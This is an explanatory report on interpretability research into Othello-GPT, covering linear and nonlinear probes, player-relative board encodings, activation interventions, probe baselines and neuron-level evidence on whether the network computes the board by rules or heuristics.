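# Do Othello world-model findings replicate across architectures and training data?

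## What was found in the first Othello model?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built the first one in *Emergent World Representations* to test the common suspicion that a language model trained to guess the next word learns a long list of correlations, or "surface statistics", and nothing resembling a model of the process that produced the words. That's hard to check with ordinary text because nobody can write the process down, whereas in Othello it is just a board and a rule for changing it.

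The first study reported in October 2022 that the network internally represents the state of the board. A follow-up in 2023 found the same representation in a much simpler form. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on the wider dispute, describes the two studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models. Later work has examined other networks, including the seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard evaluated in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*.

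Four claims about such a network are easy to confuse: that it plays legal moves, that a researcher can read the board from its internal numbers, that it uses this board when it predicts a move, and that it computes the board in a particular way, such as by the rules of the game or by many rough local tests. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 gave good evidence for the first three claims, but only clues about how the network computes the board.

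### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. *Rules and notation*, an introductory chapter for players, labels the columns a to h from left to right and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

Every move must capture at least one disc. The player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between it and another of the player's discs, then flips the whole line. We call this line a capture ray. A move can have capture rays in up to eight directions, and the player must flip the discs on all of them. A player who cannot capture passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. Under the World Othello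 Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, only the disc just placed can capture, so a disc that ends up between two enemy discs because of other flips stays as it is.

The sample game in *Rules and notation* opens f5, f6, e6, f4. Black's f5 captures e5, which lies between the new disc and Black's disc on d5. White's f6 takes e5 back along the diagonal that ends at d4. Black's e6 captures it again, this time vertically, with e4 at the far end. White's f4 then has two capture rays. One runs down through f5 to f6 and the other runs left through e4 to d4, so White flips both f5 and e4. That leaves this position, with Black to move and an asterisk on every square where Black may legally play:

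```
    a b c d e f g h
 1  . . . . . . . .
 2  . . . . . . . .
 3  . . * * * * * .
 4  . . . W W W * .
 5  . . . B B W * .
 6  . . . . B W * .
 7  . . . . . . * .
 8  . . . . . . . .
```

Black has nine legal replies. For instance, c3 is legal because White's disc on d4 lies between it and Black's disc on e5. Although c4 also touches d4, it is illegal because the line of white discs on d4, e4 and f4 ends at an empty square instead of a black disc.

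A reader can see from the list of moves which squares have discs on them, but has to follow the captures to know whose discs they are. No move in the list names e5, because a disc sat there from the start, yet that disc went from white to black, back to white and to black again within three moves. The disc on f5 is white, although Black played it. The order of moves can also matter. If White had played f4 before f6, Black's e6 would have been illegal, since e6 would have had no white disc next to it. However, the sequence e6, f6, f5 leads to the same board as f5, f6, e6.

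### A network with nothing but move lists

In this report, "the standard model" means the network that Li and colleagues studied most closely. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and an internal vector of 512 numbers for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have no tokens because they are full from the start.

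For every move in a partial game, the network looks up a vector of 512 numbers for that square. These vectors start out random, so nothing in the input indicates that e4 and e5 are neighbours or that the squares form a grid. Each of the eight layers then adds to the vectors. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, with a mask blocking information from later ones, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms the result. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the vector at the latest move into 60 scores, which determine the probability of each square being the next move. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that actually came next. The network never receives a board, a rule or the result of a game.

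Li and colleagues trained the standard model on 20 million synthetic games of randomly chosen legal moves and held back another 3,796,010 for testing. A second network, trained on championship games between human players, did less well by most measures. Because random games contain no strategy to imitate, the best a network can do with them is to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, and the standard model very nearly did. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda experimented on the same trained weights and found log probabilities clustered around −2 for legal moves and around −11 for illegal ones, which is about 13 or 14% for each legal move and less than two in 100,000 for an illegal one.

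The main measure of legality is the top-1 error, the share of positions in which the network's most probable next move is illegal. It was 0.01% for the standard model and 93.29% for the same network before training.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised games, although the game tree is far too large for that. They trained a network on 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of Black's four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the tree. Its top-1 error was 0.02%. Some boards from the missing quarter still appear in the remaining games, because different move orders can lead to the same position, but the move sequences don't, and the network receives only move sequences. Recall of whole games therefore can't explain the legal play. The top-1 error doesn't measure whether the network also identifies the other legal moves,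 since one legal move per position is enough for a perfect score.

### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network produces while it runs. Here the fact is the board state, meaning whether each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white after a given sequence of moves. Li and colleagues ran the trained network on many games, saved the 512 activations at the latest move after a given layer, and paired them with the true board, which an ordinary program can work out. They kept the network frozen, trained the probe on 80% of these pairs, and counted its errors on the other 20%. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains that a classifier of limited capacity does better when its input is more informative, so an accurate probe is a sign that the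 activations already contained the board state.

How limited the capacity is makes a difference. A linear probe has one list of 512 weights for each square and each possible answer. It multiplies activations by weights, adds up the products and picks the answer with the highest total. It can hardly work anything out for itself, so it succeeds only where the information already lies along a fixed direction in the space of activations. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

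$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\,x)\big)$$

Here x is the activation vector, the W's are weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because such a probe can combine several features, it finds more, but its success is harder to interpret. In Nanda's extreme example, a powerful enough network used as the probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch.

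The linear probes' lowest error at any layer of the standard model was 20.4%, or about 13 wrong squares out of 64, which was not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes were far more accurate. Their error fell steadily from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, or about one wrong square per board, then rose to 4.6% after the eighth. The nonlinear probe's hidden layer helped very little on an untrained network, which is some evidence that the probe wasn't computing the board state by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

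### Mine and yours

Later work overturned the claim of nonlinearity. Nanda had expected a linear form because a transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications and can easily use anything that lies along a direction. While looking through individual neurons, he found one in layer 5 that responded to two particular squares on a diagonal. With Black to move, it became active when the squares held a white disc and then a black one, and with White to move, when they held black and then white. In both cases, the pattern was an opponent's disc followed by one of the mover's own, so the neuron consistently tracked ownership rather than colour.

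Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in December 2023. They used the standard model, with the weights that Li's group had released, and a player-relative encoding, which labels each square mine, yours or empty from the view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. They trained the same kind of linear probes as before and tested them on 1,000 games kept apart from the training set. Accuracy was 90.9% at the earliest point they probed, 98.3% three layers later and 99.6% at its best.

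The table gives the lowest error that each group reported at any layer, with the accuracies from the later study turned into errors.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Both groups find that the linear probe fails with black and white, though their figures differ by a few points. The contrast is not limited to one training run. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, report almost the same figures (75.8% accuracy at best against 99.5%) for an 8-layer model they trained themselves.

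The relabelling works so well because the capture rule is the same for both players. Swapping both the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. One network predicts moves for Black and White in turn, so the relevant fact about a disc on e5, for example, is whether it belongs to the player moving next, rather than its colour.

Suppose the network stores ownership along a single direction, with a coordinate m that is +1 for mine and −1 for yours. Let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is then black when the product ms is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can't multiply m by s. Given both numbers, it can only compute a weighted sum am + bs + c, with a positive total meaning black. The total must be positive for (m, s) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding these two conditions cancels everything except c, so c must be positive. The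 total must also be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and adding those conditions shows that c must be negative, so no choice of weights gives the right colour in all four cases.

This function is exclusive or, which a single hidden layer can compute. Nanda speculates that Li's nonlinear probe had learned to compute it by reading off ownership and turn separately, then combining them. One of his checks is consistent with this account. When he trained linear probes only on positions with Black to move, or only on positions with White to move, they predicted black-and-white labels almost perfectly, as they should if s is constant. The directions the two probes found were nearly negatives of each other.

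A human player would probably never choose player-relative labels, which is presumably why nobody tried them first. In the worked game, the disc on d5 stays black through all four moves, but its player-relative label is yours, then mine, then yours, then mine.

### Changing the board in mid-computation

A researcher may be able to read the board state from a network even if that state has no influence on the network's output. The Gradient illustrates this with a story about a crow at an open window. The crow can't see the board, but it hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins calling legal moves itself. The friends then find seeds on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The layout alone does not show that the crow uses the seeds, so one friend distracts the crow and rearranges them. The crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

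The equivalent for a network is an intervention, which means changing its activations during a run to see whether its predictions change as expected. In the position printed above, suppose the disc on e5 were white instead of black. Three of Black's nine replies (c3, g3 and g7) would become illegal, because each captures along only one line, and that line ends at the black disc on e5. The other six would remain legal, and no new ones would appear. If the predictions come from the stored board, editing e5 in the activations should remove those three moves from the predictions and keep the other six.

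Li and colleagues carried this out as follows.

1. They gave the network a partial game and used the nonlinear probe to read the board B from its activations. They then chose a target board B′ that differs from B in one square.
2. At a chosen starting layer they took the activation vector x at the latest move and changed it by gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train a network's weights. The probe's weights stay fixed, and x itself moves in small steps of size α, in whichever direction most reduces the gap L between the probe's reading and B′: x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x.
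3. They put the edited vector back and let the network compute one more layer. This layer partly undid the edit, since its attention heads still draw on earlier moves, whose vectors nobody has touched.
4. They edited again, and alternated between editing and computing up to the last layer, from which the prediction comes.
5. They counted the legal moves on B′, took that number of top predictions from the network, and added up the illegal moves on its list and the legal ones missing from it.

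The benchmark had 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't, such as boards with two separate blocks of discs. Editing from the fourth layer onward worked best, with an average of 0.12 errors on the reachable positions and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The unedited network's predictions, scored against the moves legal on B′, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The list of predicted moves is exactly as long as the set of legal moves, so each wrong entry displaces a right one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that in at least 94% of the reachable cases, the network got every move right for a board that its input did not describe.

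The unreachable positions are the harder test because no game in any training set leads to them, so the network can't have learned to associate a sequence of moves directly with the legal replies there. Success on these boards is hard to explain unless a later part of the network takes the board as input and derives legal moves from it.

The method relies on gradient descent, which is powerful enough that it might push a network into a state that has little to do with its normal operation. Nanda had this suspicion, but still counted the result as very strong evidence. Nanda and colleagues then used the linear directions to intervene without gradient descent. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 with no edit. They could also erase a disc, which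 never happens in a real game, by adding the "empty" direction, and this gave 0.02 errors on average. Such a crude edit would be unlikely to work so well if the probes had found the wrong directions.

Li and colleagues also used interventions to test which squares a given prediction depends on. They edited the squares of a position one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. For the standard model, the squares that mattered were almost always those holding the discs that make the move legal, namely the opposing discs on the capture ray and the mover's own disc at the end.

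### From moves to board, and from board to moves

These experiments indicate that earlier parts of the network turn a list of moves into a representation of the board, and later parts turn that representation into a set of legal moves. At the end of 2023, no one had explained how the network does either step.

The step from moves to board is the harder of the two to explain. The standard model can't start from the opening position and update the board after every move, because each update needs the result of the one before. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. The network has eight, and the board is already nearly right about halfway through them. They could explain how the network identifies empty squares. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have occurred. A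 probe for empty against occupied squares scored 76.8% before those heads and 98.9% directly after them. They had only hints about how the network works out the colours. Some heads attend only to the mover's own past moves and others only to the opponent's. A linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting that "flipped" direction changes the predictions roughly as it should, with 0.49 errors on average against 1.69 without the edit. These findings don't explain how the network correctly tracks the colour of a disc that has been captured three times in a row.

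The step from board to legal moves looks easier because it involves no history. Capturing in a given direction requires opposing discs next to the empty square "and" one of the mover's own discs behind them. The eight directions are joined by "or", since a move is legal if it captures in any of them. Li and colleagues could detect the "and" with their single-square edits, but not the "or". For example, White's f4 in the worked game captures along two rays, so changing f5 alone would leave the move legal through e4. They left this problem to future research. The layer-5 neuron that led Nanda to the idea of "mine" and "yours" looks like a detector for one short capture ray at one place on the board. It raises the score of the empty square at the start of that ray, but it also slightly raises the score of the square with the opponent's disc on it, where nobody can play. Nanda had no explanation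 for the second effect.

From around move 30, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, the reverse of the expected order. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so the model may be able to find legal moves with a cruder test. Yet edits to the stored board worked in those positions, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988. The stored board evidently still influences the predictions, alongside some other route that nobody had identified.

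## What has to be shown before the finding counts as replicated?

A researcher who reports that the world-model finding replicates in a new Othello network may have tested any of four claims: that the network plays legal moves, that the board can be read from its internal activations, that the network uses this representation of the board, or that it computes the board in a particular way. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. Counting illegal moves is the easiest test, though it is harder to do well than it looks. Finding out how the network computes the board takes the most work, because a researcher has to trace the computation through individual neurons and attention heads.

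### Counting illegal moves

Many replications measure legality by top-1 error. Yuan and Søgaard, for example, adopted this measure from the first study and added a harder version in which the network has to generate two moves in a row.

Top-1 error is a lenient measure because it checks only whether the network's most probable move is legal. In the worked game, Black has nine legal replies after f5, f6, e6, f4. Suppose a network's most probable move is c3, which is legal, at 20%, but it also gives 15% to c4, which is illegal. The position still counts as a success.

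Top-k legality is a stricter alternative. It is the share of the network's k most probable moves that are legal, where k is the number of legal moves in the position. Here k is nine, so if c4 pushes one legal move off the list, the score is 8/9, or 89%. A network gets 100% only if it ranks every legal move above every illegal one. Li and colleagues scored their interventions on such a list, but their main figure for ordinary play is the top-1 error.

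Top-k legality still doesn't measure how much probability the model puts on illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up this probability for the standard model and averaged it over 1,000 games. The average grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Few moves are legal by then, so a network that puts 93% on them can have perfect top-1 and top-k scores. But if it sampled move 58 from its own probabilities, it would play an illegal move about one time in 14.

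A score that covers the whole distribution comes from Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,U)}$$

P is the correct distribution, which for random games is an even spread over the legal moves. Q is the network's distribution, and U is an even spread over all moves, legal or not. The divergence D measures how much worse the second distribution predicts when the first is correct. The score is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for random guessing. The denominator adjusts for the fact that guessing does better in positions with many legal moves. With 60 possible moves and nine legal ones, a network that spreads 93% of its probability evenly over the legal moves scores 1 − 0.073/1.90, or about 0.96.

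Any of these scores can hide a weakness when averaged over whole games. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested the released standard model on 1,000 new random games. It predicted a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%), but in 98.67% of positions directly after a pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the moves themselves that the same player moves again. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) reports a bigger gap for a network trained on real games and tested on random sequences. The network predicts a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves.

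The choice of test games matters even more. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess, and those with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. They then built an opponent that always chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. It forced a network trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move in 97.2% of 1,000 games. The opponent needs access to the network's probabilities, and ordinary play would rarely lead to the same positions. But it made only legal moves, so a network that had fully learned the rules would have replied legally every time.

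### Legal play doesn't require the whole board

If h8 is the last empty square, whether either player can move there depends only on the 21 discs in row 8, column h and the long diagonal through h8. The colours of the other 42 discs can't affect any remaining move. Training rewards a network only for predicting moves, so it could discard those 42 colours and still play perfectly. A probe for the board state would then fail on most of the board.

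Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, state the general point with a concept from computational mechanics. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

$$P(\text{future} \mid x) = P(\text{future} \mid x')$$

In Othello, the board and the player to move are always enough for an optimal prediction, so the causal state never has to contain more than that, and the h8 example shows that it can contain less. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore keep the causal state, but it doesn't need any further detail about the board. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that when the rules are complicated, few summaries are simpler than the board and predict equally well, which would explain why networks trained on Othello keep the board.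 This is a hypothesis, although their experiments with simplified rules fit it.

### What a probe can read without any captures

High probe accuracy can also mean less than it appears to, because much of the board can be worked out from the move list without tracking captures, as the worked game shows. The "board" on the left records only the starting discs and who played where, with no discs flipped. The board on the right is the true position. Rows 1 to 3, 7 and 8 are empty in both.

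```
    Placement only         True position
    a b c d e f g h        a b c d e f g h
 4  . . . W B W . .     4  . . . W W W . .
 5  . . . B W B . .     5  . . . B B W . .
 6  . . . . B W . .     6  . . . . B W . .
```

The two boards differ on e4, e5 and f5, so the placement board is right on 61 of 64 squares, or 95%, even though it ignores the capture rule. Of those 61 squares, 56 are empty. The placement board is right on only five of the eight squares that hold discs.

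The accuracy a probe could reach from such simple facts about the moves is the probe floor. Garg proposes reading every probe score against this floor and against a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The useful number is then the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

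$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the level above which a probe's score begins to count as evidence that the activations reflect captures. A probe can score below it, in which case U is negative.

The floor depends on which facts count as simple, so Garg used three summaries of the moves. O1 has only the move number and the position of the square. O2 adds whether anyone played on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. O3 adds whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how many moves ago. O3 contains enough information to reconstruct the placement board above. Garg trained several kinds of classifiers on the summaries and kept the best one for each. For comparison, he probed the released standard model on the same positions, eight from each of 1,000 games.

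| Summary of the moves | Floor | Linear probe; black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe; black, white, empty | Linear probe; mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| O2: plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| O3: plus who played where | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The percentages are the share of headroom recovered, where headroom is the gap between a floor and perfect accuracy. For example, the nonlinear probe's accuracy was 0.892, so it recovered (0.892 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 72%, of the headroom above O1. The O3 floor is 0.80 for black and white and 0.81 for the player-relative encoding. About 46% of the squares were empty in these positions, and the O3 classifier got 64% of the discs right, almost the same rate as in the worked game.

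The linear black-and-white probe's accuracy of 0.745 is worse than that of the placement facts alone, so it provides no evidence that the network has computed a single flip, even though always guessing the most common answer gives only 0.46. With player-relative labels, a linear probe on the same network scores 0.986 and recovers nearly all the headroom. Nanda's relabelling therefore turned the linear result into strong evidence about captures.

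The best O3 classifier was nonlinear, which could make the comparison unfair to the linear probe. Garg repeated the comparison with linear classifiers throughout and also trained probes on the placement facts and the activations together. Adding the activations changed the accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and by 0.180 for mine and yours, so the conclusion still holds.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe needs more caution because Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, and he treats their scores as lower bounds. The nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy on the same network. That would be over 90% of the headroom above a floor of 0.80, so Garg's low figure probably reflects too little training data for the probe. More data wouldn't raise the linear black-and-white probe above the floor, though, since Li and colleagues reported only 79.6% at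 its best layer.

None of the three summaries includes even a rough estimate of captures. Garg notes that a floor that approximated captures with rules of thumb would be higher and leave less headroom. A probe that clears O3 therefore shows that the activations reflect captures, but the network might have estimated them with similar rules. Later work that compares two networks by aligning their activations also has to consider the floor, because two networks that both recorded only placement would align too.

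### The untrained network as a baseline

Li and colleagues used a different baseline, the same network before training. Its activations still depend on the moves, so a probe can recover some of the board from them. The nonlinear probes' error on this network was 25.4 to 26.4%, depending on the layer, which is roughly half the error of about 53% from guessing "empty" for every square.

The random-weight baseline controls for the information about the moves that the architecture preserves without training, and for the probe's own ability to turn that information into a board. The fall in probe error from about 25% to 1.7% must therefore come from what the network learned in training.

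Training could teach a network to keep a clear record of who played where without teaching it captures, and comparing it with an untrained network wouldn't reveal the difference. For example, the linear black-and-white probe beats the untrained network but not the O3 floor.

Brodjian and colleagues trained their own network of the standard model's size and measured both kinds of baseline on a scale where 0 means always guessing each square's most common content and 1 means no errors. A linear probe scored 0.577 on the untrained network, 0.792 on the raw list of moves and 0.975 on the trained network. Random weights evidently make some of the information in the move list harder for a linear probe to read. A replication that reports only the random-network baseline therefore leaves out the one that is harder to beat.

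### A readable board may have no effect

Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same architecture on simplified versions of Othello. In one of them, a move must still enclose opposing discs, but the enclosed discs keep their colour. Every game then fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. Probes recover this board without error from the trained network, an untrained one and the raw moves. Because the trained network can't beat these baselines, even a perfect score gives no information about it.

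They then tried to change the colour of one disc in the activations, in three ways:

- They moved the activations along the directions that the linear probe had found.
- They used gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, as Li and colleagues had done.
- They overwrote the activations at one layer with a vector that a separate small network had learned to produce from the board.

The score for an edit runs from −1, if the network's predictions still fit the old board, to +1, if they fit the new one. In standard Othello the three methods scored between +0.81 and +0.83. In the game without flips they scored between −0.97 and −0.93, against −0.98 with no edit at all. In that game the network predicts legal moves almost perfectly and the board can be read from it perfectly, but editing the represented board has practically no effect on its predictions. The network does not need to represent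 a disc's colour separately, because the square already determines it.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. In one variant of the game, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and flips still happen. Brodjian and colleagues require a score of +0.4 for success. In this variant, linear directions scored +0.35 and gradient descent −0.06, but overwriting the activations scored +0.66. A researcher who had tried only the first two methods, which rely on probes, would have wrongly concluded that the network could not be controlled by editing its board representation.

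Edits can also fail because they are made too late in the network. In the standard game, the linear edits and the overwriting worked best after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers and failed from the sixth onward. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were most accurate after the seventh layer. The board may therefore be easiest to read at a layer where the network has already finished using it.

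In one of Balogh and Jelasity's attacks on chess networks, the opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. Even when the network then made an illegal move, the board that the probe read was usually accurate enough to rule that move out (in 81 to 98% of cases for networks with the largest training sets). They conclude that the board plays no causal role in most of their networks. Their evidence is good for the last layer, but their probes didn't read earlier layers, and the Othello results suggest that a board could matter in the middle of a network and have no influence by the end.

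### A successful edit doesn't reveal the method

Two programs that predict legal moves might work out the board differently. One might replay the game from the start, flipping discs after every move. The other might use a long list of patterns for each square, such as "someone played e6 soon after f6", that usually indicate the disc's colour. If both store the board in the same place and use the same routine to find legal moves on it, changing a disc on the stored board changes both programs' predictions in exactly the same way, because the edit happens after the step in which they differ.

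Brodjian and colleagues found a case in which a successful edit is misleading about what a network computes. They trained a transformer on a simple world where two discs drift across a flat space, with each frame shown as a single row of 128 pixels. Overwriting the activations with a vector computed from new disc positions scored +0.59, so the network can be steered by position. But when they fed activations from the middle layers directly into the output layer, they got a rough version of the next frame after three layers and most of it after five. The overwriting seems to work by inserting a partly formed next frame, and the network may never compute the discs' positions.

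For the same reason, successfully editing the board representation in a new network does not show whether that network computes captures the way the standard model does. Evidence about how a network computes captures has to come from the parts that build its board representation, and most such evidence concerns only the standard model.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's predictions for different openings that reach the same board. This tests whether the network is consistent without using probes, but it doesn't identify a method either.

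### What a comparison must match

A difference between two networks is easy to misread if the measurements differ as well. A comparison should match at least the following:

- The legality reached, preferably as top-k legality on the same games. If one network plays worse, its less accurate board may only mean that it needed more training.
- The type of probe and the amount of data it learns from. On the standard model, nonlinear probes for black and white scored 89% in Garg's experiment and 98% in Li and colleagues'.
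- The encoding. Garg's linear probes scored 75% or 99% on one network, depending on whether the labels were colours or mine and yours.
- The layer. Networks of different depths have no common numbering, so the fairest choice is to probe every layer and pick the best one on games kept apart from the final test, as Garg did.
- The baseline. Each architecture needs its own untrained version, and both networks need a floor computed on the same positions, since the placement board is right on 95% of squares after four moves and on far fewer later.

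## Does the standard model work by rules or by heuristics?

Experiments that edit the stored board show that the standard model uses it, but not how the model computes the board or gets from it to legal moves. Since 2024, researchers have studied individual neurons and attention heads to find out, but they haven't found any component that applies the capture rule the same way everywhere on the board. To find legal moves, the model relies heavily on neurons that each check an exact condition on a few fixed squares. To work out who owns each disc, it seems to add up many rough local guesses, though researchers have explained only a small part of this step.

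### Three kinds of condition

A shared rule is one computation that the network applies in the same way everywhere on the board. For example, the capture rule as a person states it is the same whether the line of discs starts at c3 or g7.

A square-specific rule is an exact condition that a neuron or circuit checks for one fixed place on the board. One from the worked game is "c3 is empty, d4 is yours and e5 is mine, so c3 is legal". This rule is always true, but it applies only to that line of squares.

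A heuristic is a local condition that is often but not always correct, so other parts of the network must correct its errors.

The neurons are in the MLPs, with 2,048 in each of the eight layers. Researchers name them by layer and number, counting both from 0, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer. Unlike players, they label squares with a letter for the row and a number, also counted from 0, for the column. Their A4, B4, C4 and D4 are a player's e1, e2, e3 and e4, a line from the edge of the board to one of the four centre squares. From here on, capital letters mark the researchers' labels and small letters mark the players'.

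| Kind | Example | What it does | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rule | No neuron known; head 2 in layer 0 comes closest | Passes on which square the last player used, whichever square it was | None reported |
| Square-specific rule | L0N1442 | Fires when someone has just played B3 | None in 50 games |
| Heuristic | L1N421 | Fires when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks the column as that player's | Wrong in 7 of 50 games |

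The table has an attention head in its first row because a single neuron could hardly apply the capture rule everywhere. A neuron's input and output weights are fixed, so it always reads from the same squares and writes to the same squares. A network that relied on neurons would need a separate copy of the rule for each place on the board. A complete set of exact copies would amount to the shared rule written out in full, much as a compiler can turn a short loop into a long series of separate checks. It is therefore worth finding out whether a neuron's conclusion always follows from its condition, and whether the network has matching neurons for the other places on the board.

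### Which squares are empty

The best-understood part of the model's board representation is how it tells empty squares from occupied ones. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from a 2024 project to reverse-engineer the standard model, identifies a layer 0 neuron for every square where a player can place a disc. Each neuron fires when, and only when, someone has just played on its square, as L0N1442 does for B3. The author compiled the list of neurons from one game and checked it by hand in others.

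One move later that neuron is inactive, and attention heads provide the information instead. Head 2 in layer 0 copies which square was played one move ago, and head 3 copies which was played two moves ago. Both heads treat all squares alike, so they come closest to a shared rule, but they only copy from the list of moves and don't work out any captures. Based on where other heads attend, the author expected them to do the same for older moves, but did not trace them.

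### One guess about a column

Ownership is harder. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the same project, looks for a case where the network's representation of a disc changes between two layers. Early in one game, a probe gave C4 about equal odds of being mine or yours after layer 0, and correctly classified it as yours after layer 1. Neuron L1N421 contributed most to the change.

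Neuron L1N421 fires if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. This heuristic is sensible because every legal move captures something, and a player who places a disc on A4 with other discs directly below it has often captured down that column. But the move could also have captured along the edge or a diagonal and left the column unchanged. L1N421 fires in either case, because it responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to whose discs they are.

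The author traced how the network carries out part of this check:

1. When someone plays A4, neuron L0N260 fires and pushes L1N421 to fire as well.
2. Neuron L0N377 holds L1N421 back if B4 is empty.
3. If someone played B4 earlier in the game, three attention heads in layer 0 bring that information forward and silence L0N377, which leaves L1N421 free to fire.

There is presumably a similar mechanism for C4, but the author didn't look for it.

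The neuron followed this condition in all 50 games the author examined. In 13, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "yours" after A4. In six of these games that square was empty, and L1N421 correctly did not fire. In the other seven it was "mine", and L1N421 fired anyway. Those seven are about one in six of its firings, assuming that someone played A4 in every game.

The network recovered in all seven games. The probe's reading settled on the correct owner after layer 3 in four games, after layer 4 in two, and after layer 1 in one, where other components evidently outweighed L1N421 immediately. In two of the seven games, the reading was wrong after layer 0, before L1N421 could have had any effect, so this neuron can't be the only source of such mistakes.

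Even in the case that led to its discovery, L1N421's response to A4 accounts for only 20 to 25% of the change in the network's reading of C4. Two more neurons in the same layer, which also push squares in that column towards "yours", contributed a further 30% of the combined effect of the layer's neurons. The group also found that the condition does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, whereas a shared rule would.

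The group's best guess was that the network computes the whole board with a "bag of heuristics" of this type. The probe's readings of individual squares support this, because they often swing back and forth in layers 0 to 4, as they should if the network is adding up the outputs of many unreliable heuristics. However, one traced circuit and a general pattern in the readings are weak evidence for a claim about all 64 squares, and the group could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

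### Remembering the older colours

Guesses about the latest move can't be the whole method, because most discs didn't change on that move. A student who studied the standard model for a bachelor's thesis, written up in 2025, proposed that attention heads supply the colours of the other discs by copying them from earlier positions. A transformer can't update a finished board move by move, but each layer can use the unfinished boards that the previous layer computed for earlier moves.

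Most heads attend to only one player's past moves, and those that attend to the opponent's have to swap "mine" and "yours" in what they copy. The heads attend less to distant moves, and a position in which the square had just been flipped gets more weight. The result is roughly a weighted average of the square's past colours, in which the most recent flip usually has the largest weight.

In the student's main example, the network wrongly recorded D3 as white at move 18, although Black had captured it at move 16. At move 19, the attention heads in layer 1 retrieved information about the capture and corrected D3 to black, its colour before the move just played. That move had flipped D3 again, and a neuron in the same layer, L1N1411, then recorded the flip.

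The student tested the copying account on 64,000 games by computing what the attention layers would write if they used only a few directions, such as "mine", "yours" and "flipped". The predicted colours matched those the real attention layers wrote for 81.8% of occupied squares. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square, and overall agreement fell to 76.8% when the calculation used only the "flipped" direction. So the account captures much of what the heads do, but the student calls it a rough approximation.

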